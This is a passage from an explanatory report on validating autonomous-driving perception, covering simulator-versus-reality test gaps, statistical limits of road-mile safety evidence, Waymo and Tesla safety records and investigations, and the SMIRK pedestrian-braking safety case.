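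To make the networks fail, the researchers altered the images during the drive with 19 effects, such as blur, fog and noise, at five strengths each. Testing three networks this way gave 285 pairs of simulated and physical laps. They rated the severity of each failure by how early in the lap it happened and whether the car got back onto the track. The severity was the same in 165 pairs (58%), worse on the physical car in 76 (27%) and worse in the simulator in 44 (15%).

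The published results also allow an approximate count of passes and failures. The lower row is less certain because two of the paper's tables differ by a few laps.

| | Passed on the physical car | Failed on the physical car |
|---|---|---|
| Passed in the simulator | 61 | 25 |
| Failed in the simulator | About 18 | About 181 |

The car failed in reality in 25 (29%) of the 86 tests it had passed in simulation, which is a high rate of false confidence. Only about 9% of the simulated failures were false alarms.

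The simulator was too hard, rather than too easy, when the test used adversarial patterns, which are faint overlays calculated to push the steering to one side. The virtual car did worse than the physical one in 16 of 36 pairs of laps and never did better. Chauffeur failed in 8 of 12 simulated laps and in none of the 12 physical ones. The researchers think that noise in real images disrupts the patterns.

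Each design had separate networks for the two environments, so the experiment does not show what would happen if a developer tested a network in the simulator and then put the same network in the car. The fog and blur were also artificial in both environments. A small car on a track without traffic does not encounter most of what a full-size car has to perceive, and the results concern only steering.

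The study also tested a way of choosing which simulated passes to repeat on the physical car. The researchers estimated each network's uncertainty by processing every image many times with random parts of the network switched off, and measuring how much the steering angle varied. Repeating only the passes with above-median uncertainty would have required 42 physical laps instead of 86 and found 21 of the 25 failures. They checked the rule on the same laps they used to set the median, so it may work less well on new ones.

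### One pedestrian test in two simulators

Two simulators that both reproduce reality accurately should give the same test result. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020), Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues repeated one test in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They tested PeVi, a system that uses a camera and other sensor data to detect pedestrians and warns the driver, but does not brake.

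The scene was simple, with a car on a straight road and a pedestrian crossing from the right. A search program varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's starting position, direction and speed to find dangerous situations. The researchers ran the search 40 times in each simulator, producing 400 scenarios per simulator. A scenario counted as a safety violation if PeVi had not detected the pedestrian and the car hit or nearly hit them.

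The totals were almost equal, with 229 violations in PreScan and 236 in Pro-SiVIC. The researchers then ran the scenarios from each simulator in the other.

| Scenarios found in | Violations there | Still violations in the other simulator |
|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 of 400 | 78 (34%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 of 400 | 212 (90%) |

Of the 151 PreScan violations that did not recur in Pro-SiVIC, PeVi detected the pedestrian in 45. In the other 106, the car and the pedestrian no longer came close to each other, so the simulators differed in how they moved the car or the pedestrian. In another 38 scenarios, PeVi detected the pedestrian in PreScan but missed them in Pro-SiVIC. None of the Pro-SiVIC scenarios caused such detection disagreements when they ran in PreScan.

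The two versions of the scene looked slightly different. The pedestrian was a man swinging his arms in PreScan and a woman pumping hers like a sprinter in Pro-SiVIC. One version had an open horizon and the other had mountains. The researchers could not say whether these details, the simulated sensors or PeVi itself caused the differences in detection.

They also looked for conditions that would explain the violations. The most important were a car speed above about 68 km/h in PreScan and the pedestrian's direction and speed in Pro-SiVIC. The only conclusion that held in both simulators was that PeVi failed in every generated scenario in which the car drove at 72 km/h or more.

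Borg and colleagues recommend testing in more than one simulator, which can identify results that depend on a single simulator. Their study did not include a real car, however, so it cannot show which simulator was closer to reality. Two simulators can also agree and both be wrong if they share a simplification, such as pedestrians who never carry anything.

### When repeated runs give different results

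Some simulators give different results when a tester runs the same scenario twice. In the Pro-SiVIC set-up, PeVi did not receive about a fifth of the simulator's messages because its program could not process them fast enough. Borg and colleagues therefore ran each scenario 20 times and used the most frequent measurements. This is a reasonable way to handle the lost messages, which mostly repeated the content of the messages around them. But if a network really fails in one run out of ten, this method will usually hide the failure.

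A single run can also miss an intermittent failure. If a test fails one time in ten, a single run passes 90% of the time, and 20 runs all pass about 12% of the time.

Random variation also makes a simulator look less accurate than it is. Suppose a car fails in 10% of runs in some scenario, both on the road and in a perfect simulator. If a tester compares one simulated run with one real run, the results will differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), even though there is no reality gap.

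*Mind the Gap!* had only one lap per condition in each environment, so chance could account for some of the differences in pass or fail results, which occurred in about 43 of the 285 pairs (15%). Chance is a less likely explanation for the imbalance in severity, because a split as uneven as 76 to 44 would occur less than 1% of the time by chance alone.

Repeating a simulation reduces random variation but does not correct the simulator's systematic errors. If the simulated fog is too thin, a thousand runs will give a precise estimate of the network's performance in that fog, which may differ from its performance in real fog.

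### Evidence that a result holds on the road

Researchers have put more work into narrowing the gap between simulation and reality than into finding out when it changes a test result. In their October 2026 mapping study, Lambertenghi and colleagues selected 235 studies from 4,195 publications since 2018. Of these, 76% try to reduce the gap, while the rest only measure it. Fifteen of the studies that propose a way to reduce the gap do not substantively evaluate whether it works.

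The mapping sorts the main measurements into four families: sensor data and perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Sensor and perception measures appear in 107 studies and safety outcomes in 34. Only 61 studies use measures from at least two families, 9 from at least three, and 3 from all four. These figures cover peer-reviewed research and leave out unpublished work at companies.

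A study may include several kinds of measurement without showing how they are connected. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe how a flaw in the simulated images may change the car's behaviour, which may then change the test result. Each of these effects needs its own evidence. More realistic images may have no effect on the driving, whereas a small timing error can turn a pass into a failure if the car only just stops in time.

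The most direct evidence would come from paired tests, in which the same version of the network runs in the simulator and in a real car, in corresponding scenarios and with the same limits for passing. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend publishing all four combinations of pass and fail, as in the table for the small car above, and reporting separately on scenarios close to the limit. Testers also need to repeat runs where possible and use scenarios that were not used to tune the simulator.

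Paired tests can put an upper limit on the share of simulated passes that are false, meaning that the network fails the same scenario in the real car. Suppose a tester randomly picks 59 scenarios that a network passed in the simulator, repeats them with the real car and sees no failures. If 5% or more of the simulated passes were false, the chance of 59 clean runs would be at most 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of simulated passes are false. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than 0.1% are false would take about 3,000 clean runs. Both results apply only to the kind of scenario in the sample.

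An imperfect simulator can still reduce the amount of real driving needed. Sim2Val, a method that Lambertenghi and colleagues cite, uses paired runs to correct estimates of real-world performance. The underlying technique, called control variates, works best when simulated runs are plentiful. If *r* is the correlation between simulated and real results in the same scenarios, the variance of the estimate can fall to:

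variance from real runs alone × (1 − *r*²)

If simulated and real results have a correlation of 0.8, a tester needs about 36% as many real runs to get the same precision as real testing alone. If the correlation is 0.5, the tester needs 75% as many.

The evidence must also cover the part of the car that the claim is about. Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, allows idealised perception in its virtual tests, meaning that the simulator gives the driving software the correct objects. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, these tests can support a limited assessment of the car but do not show that its perception is robust. Guidelines from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) recommend comparing virtual and physical tests, and justifying any conclusion about conditions that the comparison did not cover.

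These comparisons can become outdated when a new camera, a retrained network or a simulator update changes which differences matter. Lambertenghi and colleagues want methods that identify which earlier results still apply, so that developers don't have to repeat every physical test. Chauffeur made large errors on images that Autumn handled well, which suggests that a new network needs at least a fresh comparison of its errors on real and simulated images.

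## What does road testing add, and how many miles would prove safety?

Road tests expose a car to physical conditions that simulators tend to leave out. Dead insects can cover part of a camera lens, low sun can wash out the picture, and vibration can turn a camera in its mounting. A half-degree turn shifts the estimated position of a cyclist 50 metres ahead by about 44 centimetres to one side, which may be enough for the car to place the cyclist outside its lane. The on-board computer may also slow down when it gets hot, so the planner works with older results than it did in the laboratory.

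People on the road also respond to the car in ways that are hard to model. A pedestrian may wait because the car is moving fast, or step out after learning that these cars always stop.

Weather can produce scenes that rarely appear in any dataset. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* records that on April 20, 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The recall covers Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation driving software as it was before the operational changes the company made that day.

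### What each kind of road test shows

On a test track, engineers can measure how far away a real camera first detects a dummy and how long the car takes to brake. They can also repeat a dangerous scene without risking anyone's life. But they can stage only the scenes they have thought of, and the dummies look similar.

Supervised driving on public roads exposes the software to scenes that nobody thought of. But the safety driver prevents many crashes, so the test does not show how most of the software's mistakes would have ended. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock from the research organisation RAND, describes how developers analyse a takeover to work out whether the car would have crashed without it. That analysis depends on a simulation or an engineer's judgement.

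Shadow mode can cover far more miles. If 100,000 customers' cars each drive 30 miles a day with the new software running silently, the fleet covers 275 million miles in about three months. Those miles don't directly measure how often the software would crash, because people were driving. They are more useful for measuring false alarms. Suppose that in 3 million miles the software would have braked hard 600 times when the driver did not, and reviewers find no reason to brake in 570 of those cases. The software would then brake for nothing about once every 5,300 miles. This estimate doesn't require closed-loop testing, because the software's decision to brake is already the mistake. Missed objects are harder to judge, because the human driver reacts to them anyway.

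Only driverless operation shows what happens when no driver corrects the software's decisions. It also exposes other people to the failures the test is meant to find, a problem Lambertenghi and colleagues point out for road testing in general.

### Why takeovers are weak evidence

A disengagement occurs when the safety driver takes over or the software hands back control. Companies have reported their disengagements to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, but ranking companies by miles per disengagement may be misleading.

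The takeover rate depends heavily on the driver and the route. A cautious driver takes over at every doubt, while a more relaxed one waits to see whether the car will correct itself, which lowers the rate for the same software but increases the risk. A company that tests on wide suburban roads will report fewer takeovers than one that tests in a crowded city centre. The count also leaves out mistakes the driver didn't notice, such as when the software misses a pedestrian who happens to stay on the pavement.

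Small counts also vary by chance, as with the steering network that needed two interventions in a Lexus one day and none the next. If the true average were one intervention per run, 37% of runs would have none and 26% would have two or more.

Disengagements are still useful to the developer, who can examine each one to find out what went wrong. They are a poor basis for comparing companies or estimating how often a car would crash without a driver. The Tempe crash in 2018 also showed that a safety driver may not be watching the road.

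### The rule of three

The simplest way to prove safety is to drive a long way without a failure. Suppose the car has the same small probability *p* of a failure in every mile, and that the miles are independent of one another. The chance of driving *n* miles without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which for small *p* is almost exactly e^(−*pn*). The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which such a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

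e^(−*pn*) = 0.05, so *pn* = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and *p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the statistical rule of three, if a fleet drives a million miles without a serious crash, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below 3 serious crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the cities where Waymo operates have about 0.2 per million miles.

Kalra and Paddock applied the exact version of this formula to deaths on US roads. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and 3 divided by that rate gives about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to drive that far. They also calculated how many miles it would take to measure a rate precisely, or to show that it is lower than the rate for human drivers.

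| Aim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than this, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that the rate is lower, if it is really 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

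Safety claims about less severe crashes need fewer miles because those crashes happen more often. The second row, for example, requires about 96 events, or (1.96/0.2)², whatever their severity. People are injured about 70 times as often as they are killed, so a claim about injuries needs about one-seventieth as many miles as one about deaths.

The 275 million miles are enough only if nobody dies. The same confidence requires about 435 million miles after one death and about 578 million after two. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components. At 50% confidence, 64 million miles without a death would be enough, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would pass the test half the time.

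A much safer car needs fewer test miles than the table suggests. A fleet that caused 80% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers would average about 1.3 deaths over 578 million miles. It would have an 87% chance of causing two or fewer, few enough to show that it is safer than human drivers. That distance is far below the 11 billion miles needed to detect a 20% improvement, but it is still more than any company could drive before release.

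The human benchmark also changes over time. The US traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a self-driving car that matched human drivers in one decade might be less safe than human drivers in the next.

### Why new software weakens old miles

The calculation of how many miles would prove safety treats every mile as a repetition of the same trial. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini on this assumption, which requires that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. But driving software changes often, and a new release may fail in situations that the old one handled well.

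A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week and gets new software every six weeks covers 24 million miles per release. If nobody dies in that distance, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 12.5 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 11 times the human rate. Human drivers have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so they would have about five over the same distance. A release with none would have a rate below 0.125 per million miles at 95% confidence. A developer can therefore compare a single release with human drivers on serious injuries, but not on deaths.

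Using injuries as a stand-in for deaths also requires assuming that the software's crashes are as likely to kill as human drivers' crashes. That assumption would be wrong for a car that rarely crashes but fails to brake when it does.

Miles driven before a software change can still provide some evidence of safety. If engineers can show that a new release behaves exactly like the old one except in car parks, the earlier record on main roads still counts. This is hard to show for a retrained network, because retraining may have changed its output on any image.

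The evidence weakens in the same way when the car drives in different places or at different times. A record from dry cities does not show how safely the car drives in snow. More miles on the same streets also add less evidence than the rule assumes, because each street has much the same difficulties every day.

### What the driverless record shows

Kalra and Paddock thought it impossible to drive the required miles before release, and those miles have largely been driven after it. When they wrote, Google's fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles, nearly always with trained operators. Google's project became Waymo, which reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

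| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference | Approximate number of Waymo crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | 183 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | 80 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | 3 |

The figures count every crash regardless of who was at fault. The last row is based on only three crashes. At 95% confidence, the long-run average over the same distance could be as high as about 8.8, but human drivers would have had about 58, so the reduction would still be about 85%. Waymo takes the severity of crashes from police reports and marks a case as unknown if it cannot get the report in time, so the true number could be slightly higher.

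Waymo does not publish a separate result for deaths because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant one. Its total of 271.3 million miles is close to the 275 million given by the rule of three, but that rule requires a record without any deaths, and the US average it uses, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, includes freeways, rural roads and motorcycles. Waymo has instead simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This method needs far fewer miles, but its results depend on how realistic the simulation is.

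The human benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage in the areas where Waymo operates. It covers passenger vehicles, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Waymo also raises the human injury-crash rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

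Comparisons of crash rates can also mislead when the units differ. Waymo counts vehicles in crashes, and the average US crash involves 1.8 vehicles. In 2022 there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Kalra and Paddock count crashes, at 190 per 100 million miles, so a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would look almost twice as dangerous if its crashed-vehicle rate were compared with theirs.

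The choice of human benchmark strongly affects the results for single cities. Waymo's cars had similar injury crash rates in Phoenix and San Francisco, at 0.56 and 0.67 per million miles. But the reductions relative to human drivers were 71% and 90%, because the human rate was 1.95 in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco.

Waymo's researchers developed the method in peer-reviewed papers. The most recent, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covers 56.7 million miles, about a fifth of the current total. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, made an independent comparison. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers over about 50 million miles, counting only crashes that a person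 would normally report to the police. The injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure. The overall reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

The IIHS researchers had to judge which crashes a person would have reported, and they put the share at only 22% of the 736 crashes in their data, which covered Waymo and other companies. They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because no other company publishes its driverless mileage. IIHS concludes that the federal reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

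Another criticism is that the average human driver is too easy to beat. ArenaEV's *Autonomous EVs outperform human drivers according to Waymo safety data* objects that the benchmark includes old cars without modern safety technology. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, suggests this matters little, since Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, and nobody has reliable figures for how far sober, attentive people drive.

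These numbers measure the whole driving system, including the planner and the remote staff who advise the car, so they don't show how good its perception is. They also combine every software release. Waymo defends this by arguing that most of the miles are recent and that smaller groups would give less certain results. It also evaluates each new release separately before using it.

### Waymo and the school buses

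One such release introduced a fault that would not have shown up in the crash figures. US states generally require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some of its cars stopped for such a bus and then drove on too early.

Waymo's software already had a feature that moved the car out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, so it sometimes treated the car as blocking a school bus, and the car drove past. Waymo's fleet monitoring recorded the first known case on September 22. Engineers identified the cause in October and updated all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and 17. The company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

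Tests of the detector on held-out data would not have exposed this fault if, as Waymo's account implies, the car recognised the bus and the mistake came from prediction. Log replay could have exposed it by showing that the new release's predictions for recorded stopped school buses differed from the old release's. A closed-loop simulation could also have exposed it if the bus stayed stopped long enough for the car to stop waiting. Both methods depend on testers including enough such scenes. The rule of three applies to encounters as well as miles, so a few dozen encounters without a fault would rule out only a frequent one.

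On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus was loading children. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. This account, from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), is preliminary, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Testing the driving software alone could not have caught the assistant's mistake, but a rehearsal with real assistants and recorded bus scenes might have.

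After the recall, in November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which draws on the agency's filing, reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after November 17, 2025, when Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo says it has had no citations since March. The inquiry will examine whether the fix was adequate, which NHTSA has not yet decided.

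### Tesla's cameras in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system, so the driver must watch the road. It relies on cameras alone, and Tesla added software to detect when glare, fog or dust impairs them and warn the driver. NHTSA is investigating whether that software works.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency has reviewed, FSD did not detect the poor visibility, or did not warn the driver, until immediately before impact. Tesla's records showed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla found that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine.

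NHTSA says these results raise concerns. In March 2026 it moved the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July, still refers to an "alleged defect".

Several earlier tests could have measured the problem. Testers can run the software on recordings of glare, fog and dust, and count how often it recognises that the cameras are impaired. On a track, they can measure how long before a hazard the system warns the driver. Ul Haq and colleagues used a cautious estimate of 2.7 seconds for a driver to react and brake, and a car travelling at 90 km/h covers about 68 metres in that time. In its letter, NHTSA asks for similar measurements, including how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and how much time passes between the first sign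 of poor visibility and the alert.

None of those tests shows how drivers behave after months of using a system that usually works. NHTSA writes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD had reached its limits or that they had to step in. Researchers can study drivers in a simulator, but a short session will not produce the trust that builds up over months on the road.

Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes some may be missing from the count. NHTSA has also asked for the miles driven with FSD each month since July 2024. Without a complete count of crashes and the matching mileage, nobody can calculate a crash rate for FSD in poor visibility.

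## How do the two kinds of test fit together in a safety case?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The developer starts with a claim about the whole car, such as "the car brakes in time for pedestrians", and breaks it down until a test or a calculation can support each part. Offline and online tests support different parts. Automatic emergency braking for pedestrians is a convenient example because simple physics links what the car must do to what its detector must find.

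### From stopping distance to recall

Suppose a person drives the car, and the function brakes only when a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Its operational design domain is city streets with a 50 km/h limit, by day and under street lights, on dry and wet roads, with upright pedestrians. A car at speed *v* that needs a time *t* to reach full braking and then slows at a rate *a* stops within:

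distance = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2 × *a*)

This example assumes that half a second passes between the camera image that triggers braking and full braking, with 0.1 seconds for computing and 0.4 for the brakes to build up pressure. It also assumes that the car slows at 7 metres per second squared on a dry road and 5 on a wet one. At 50 km/h in the wet, the car travels 6.9 metres during the delay and 19.3 while braking. Another 2 metres allow for error in the estimated distance and leave a small gap, so the software must have recognised the pedestrian by the time the car is 28 metres away.

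| Speed | Recognition distance, dry road | Recognition distance, wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 11 m | 13 m |
| 50 km/h | 23 m | 28 m |
| 70 km/h | 39 m | 50 m |

Raising the limit from 50 to 70 km/h nearly doubles the distance. It also makes detection harder, because a pedestrian 50 metres away is little more than half as tall in the image as one at 28 metres.

To avoid braking for an error in a single frame, the software waits for three detections in a row. If a pedestrian comes into view at 40 metres, a car at 50 km/h reaches the 28-metre mark 0.85 seconds later, which gives the detector 17 frames at 20 frames a second.

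The developers also have to decide how often the detector may fail. Suppose they want the car to stop in time in 95% of these encounters. They allow the detector to cause failures in 2%, leaving 3% for the tracker, the brakes and everything else. In at least 98% of encounters, the detector must then report the pedestrian in three consecutive frames before the car is 28 metres away.

Recall per frame cannot replace this requirement. A detector with 90% recall fails in about 1 encounter in 14,000 if its misses are independent, and in about 1 in 120 if a miss is followed by another miss 80% of the time. If it misses one pedestrian in ten in every frame, it fails in 1 encounter in 10, which is five times the limit.

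The requirement doesn't cover a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van 15 metres ahead. On a wet road the car cannot stop in that distance, but it can slow from 50 to about 38 km/h before impact, so the safety case needs a separate claim about reducing impact speed. It also needs a limit on false braking, so that the developers cannot meet the detection requirement just by accepting less confident detections.

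### Which test supports which claim

| Claim | Main test | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| The detector finds pedestrians early enough in each condition | Held-out recordings of real streets | Share of encounters with a timely detection, by lighting and road surface |
| The car stops, or slows as much as it can | Closed-loop simulation | Collisions and impact speeds |
| The car copes with rare, dangerous scenes | Closed-loop simulation | The same, for scenes that testers cannot safely stage |
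| The simulator is accurate enough | Test track with dummies | Detection distance, braking delay and stopping distance, real against simulated |
| False braking is rare | Shadow mode on public roads | Unnecessary decisions to brake per mile |
| The other tests have not left out an important situation | Driving on public roads | New kinds of failure |

The offline test needs separate encounters with pedestrians, not just more frames of the same person. If the detector passes 149 independent encounters without a failure, its developers can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 2%. Repeating the test for each of four conditions (day and night, dry and wet) takes about 600 pedestrians. Even this may be too few, because a detector that really fails in 1 encounter in 120 has only about a 29% chance of passing 149 without a failure. Developers should therefore plan for a larger test that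 allows a few failures.

Held-out recordings suit this function better than they suit a steering network, because a person drives until the car brakes and the network therefore receives images like those in human-driven recordings. Once the brakes come on, the car's response affects the images. The nose dips, which moves the pedestrian in the image, and the software may release the brakes too early if it loses track of the person. Testers need a closed loop to check whether it keeps tracking. They also cannot count on finding conditions in which an offline pass is enough, since Ul Haq and colleagues found no reliable rule for this with steering networks.

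In the simulator, testers can vary the car's speed, the pedestrian's path and the places along the road where a pedestrian could be hidden. They can render camera images for the real detector or insert missed detections at the rates they measured offline. According to guidance from the University of York, simulation can support a claim that the system handles known triggering conditions (the circumstances that set off a hazard), but it is less suited to unknown ones, so some tests with a real vehicle will always be necessary.

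Track tests check the assumptions behind the simulation. If the real brakes take 0.2 seconds longer than the simulated ones, the car travels another 2.8 metres at 50 km/h and uses up the 2-metre margin. A few dozen runs with a dummy can reveal such a delay, even though they cover only a small part of the operational design domain.

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) argues that automated driving systems are not generally consistent enough for testers to save runs by testing only the hardest cases, because a system that passes a critical test may still fail a less critical one. For example, a car could brake correctly for a pedestrian at 50 km/h but steer around the same pedestrian at 30 km/h and misjudge the gap.

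Developers test on public roads mostly to find situations missing from their other tests. They cannot expect to prove a low death rate there before release, because that would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

### SMIRK, a published safety case

Companies rarely publish a complete safety case. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents one for the machine-learning part of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs only in the Pro-SiVIC simulator. SMIRK's design follows PeVi, the pedestrian-detection system that Borg had earlier tested in two simulators.

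SMIRK's radar detects an object and calculates the time to collision. If this is below 4 seconds, a YOLOv5 detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A "safety cage" then checks for signs that the detector has made a mistake. Its main part is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. A large reconstruction error suggests that the object is unlike anything in the training data, so SMIRK does not brake for it.

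The researchers kept the operational design domain very small. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one upright pedestrian, who moves in a straight line at constant speed.

They identified two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking for something else ("ghost braking"). They judged that a driver could often make up for a missed pedestrian by braking, but could do almost nothing about ghost braking. Their requirements for the detector include the following:

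- It must find pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93%, and miss no more than 7% within 50 metres.
- It must produce at most one false detection per 1,000 images within 80 metres.
- In 99% of sequences of five images, it must not miss a pedestrian more than once.
- It must place pedestrians within 50 centimetres of their true position and process at least 10 images a second.

At 70 km/h, a car covers 78 metres in 4 seconds, which fits the 80-metre range. In the worked example, the car needs only 39 metres to stop from that speed on a dry road, so SMIRK has about two seconds to spare. Borg and colleagues checked the 4-second threshold against braking distances, but they took the 93% from an example in published guidance rather than deriving it from a limit on how often the car may hit someone. They then confirmed that it worked in their system.

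All the images came from the simulator, which had eight suitable pedestrian figures. The researchers used three for training and two for testing during development, and reserved the other three (a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker) for the final offline test. Engineers who had not helped develop the network ran that test. The results below are for about 158,000 images with objects within 80 metres, or 93,000 within 50 metres.

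| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a correct detection, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Images with a missed pedestrian, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images, within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

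The last limit is unclear because the written requirement allows 1% of sequences to fail, while the published results use 3%. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but with the safety cage on, it fails the original 1% limit.

The detector alone produced too many false detections. The safety cage solved that problem, reducing them from 330 to 23 within 80 metres, but misses over the same range rose from 210 to 2,972. All of the extra misses happened within 50 metres, where the car has least time to brake, and 92% of them were of the construction worker. The autoencoder probably treated this unfamiliar figure as something other than a person.

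These misses also came in groups. In the test, 2.3% of the five-image sequences contained two or more misses, compared with the roughly 0.4% expected if they had been independent. One reason is that SMIRK never reconsiders an object after the safety cage has rejected it, so a single mistake can stop the car from braking for that person at all.

For the closed-loop test, the researchers defined 2,430 combinations of the car's speed and the pedestrian's appearance, position, speed and direction. They chose 25 scenarios that together contained every pair of values. SMIRK braked at the first possible moment in all of them and avoided a collision in 23. In 13 more scenarios with cones, cubes and other shapes, it never braked. Repeating all 38 with random changes of up to 10% gave the same verdicts.

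In both collisions, the pedestrian started close to the car. In one, the pedestrian was 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 metres a second before hitting them. In the other, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit them at almost its full speed of 16 metres a second. Under the worked example's assumptions, the car would have slowed to about 12 metres a second, so the simulated brakes seem to have taken more than half a second to take effect. Borg and colleagues still counted both runs as passes, because SMIRK was required only to start braking, not to avoid a collision.

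The closed-loop test did not reveal the problem with the construction worker, who appeared in four of the 25 scenarios. Even if the 25 repeats count as independent evidence, 50 correct responses are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%. The offline test had tens of thousands of images of the worker, enough to find a weakness that affected about 4% of them.

The offline test's errors included some that would have been harmless. Many of its false detections were boxes that fitted a distant child too loosely to count as a match, though the car would have been right to brake for that child.

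Borg and colleagues list several gaps in their safety case:

- They did not analyse how the argument would carry over to a real vehicle, and say that nobody should ever use SMIRK in one.
- The simulated scenes contain almost nothing besides the road and the object under test, so the network had little chance to learn what a pedestrian is not.
- All pedestrians had the same radar signature, and more realistic ones might have changed the results.
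- The autoencoder was so unreliable at close range that SMIRK does not use it for objects less than 10 metres away.
- The detector was weaker when a pedestrian was only partly in the picture. With the safety cage on, it found 78% of them.

The argument nevertheless needed 34 separate documents, data sets and other pieces of evidence.

### What to do with a failure

A failure in simulation or on the road is most useful if it changes the earlier tests. Suppose the braking function fails to react to a person with an umbrella on a wet night. The engineers save the sensor data and label the person in each frame, which turns an online failure into an offline test case. They also rebuild the scene in the simulator. If the simulated car brakes in time, the simulator is missing something that mattered on the road, and the engineers have to reconsider their claims about its accuracy.

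One scene is not enough to show that a new version has fixed the problem. The engineers can search the fleet's recordings for other people with umbrellas and might find 400. They could add 250 to the training data and keep the other 150 as a test set. No drive or place should appear in both sets.

They must not train on the 150 later, even if the network still fails on some of them. A network can pass a scene it was trained on by memorizing it, so the result would no longer show how it handles an umbrella it hasn't seen.

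A test set also becomes less reliable when developers reuse it to choose between versions of a network, even if they never train on it. Suppose they try 20 versions on the same 100 scenes, and each version has a true pass rate of 90% on such scenes. The best of the 20 will usually pass about 95 by luck, and the developers will choose it and believe they have improved the detector. Keeping a separate test set unused until the release decision avoids this problem. SMIRK's developers did this, with one set for testing during development and another for the final check.

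Developers should also keep the umbrella scenes out of their estimate of overall recall, because people with umbrellas are far more common in the set than on the street. Pass rates on such a set show whether the known problem has shrunk.

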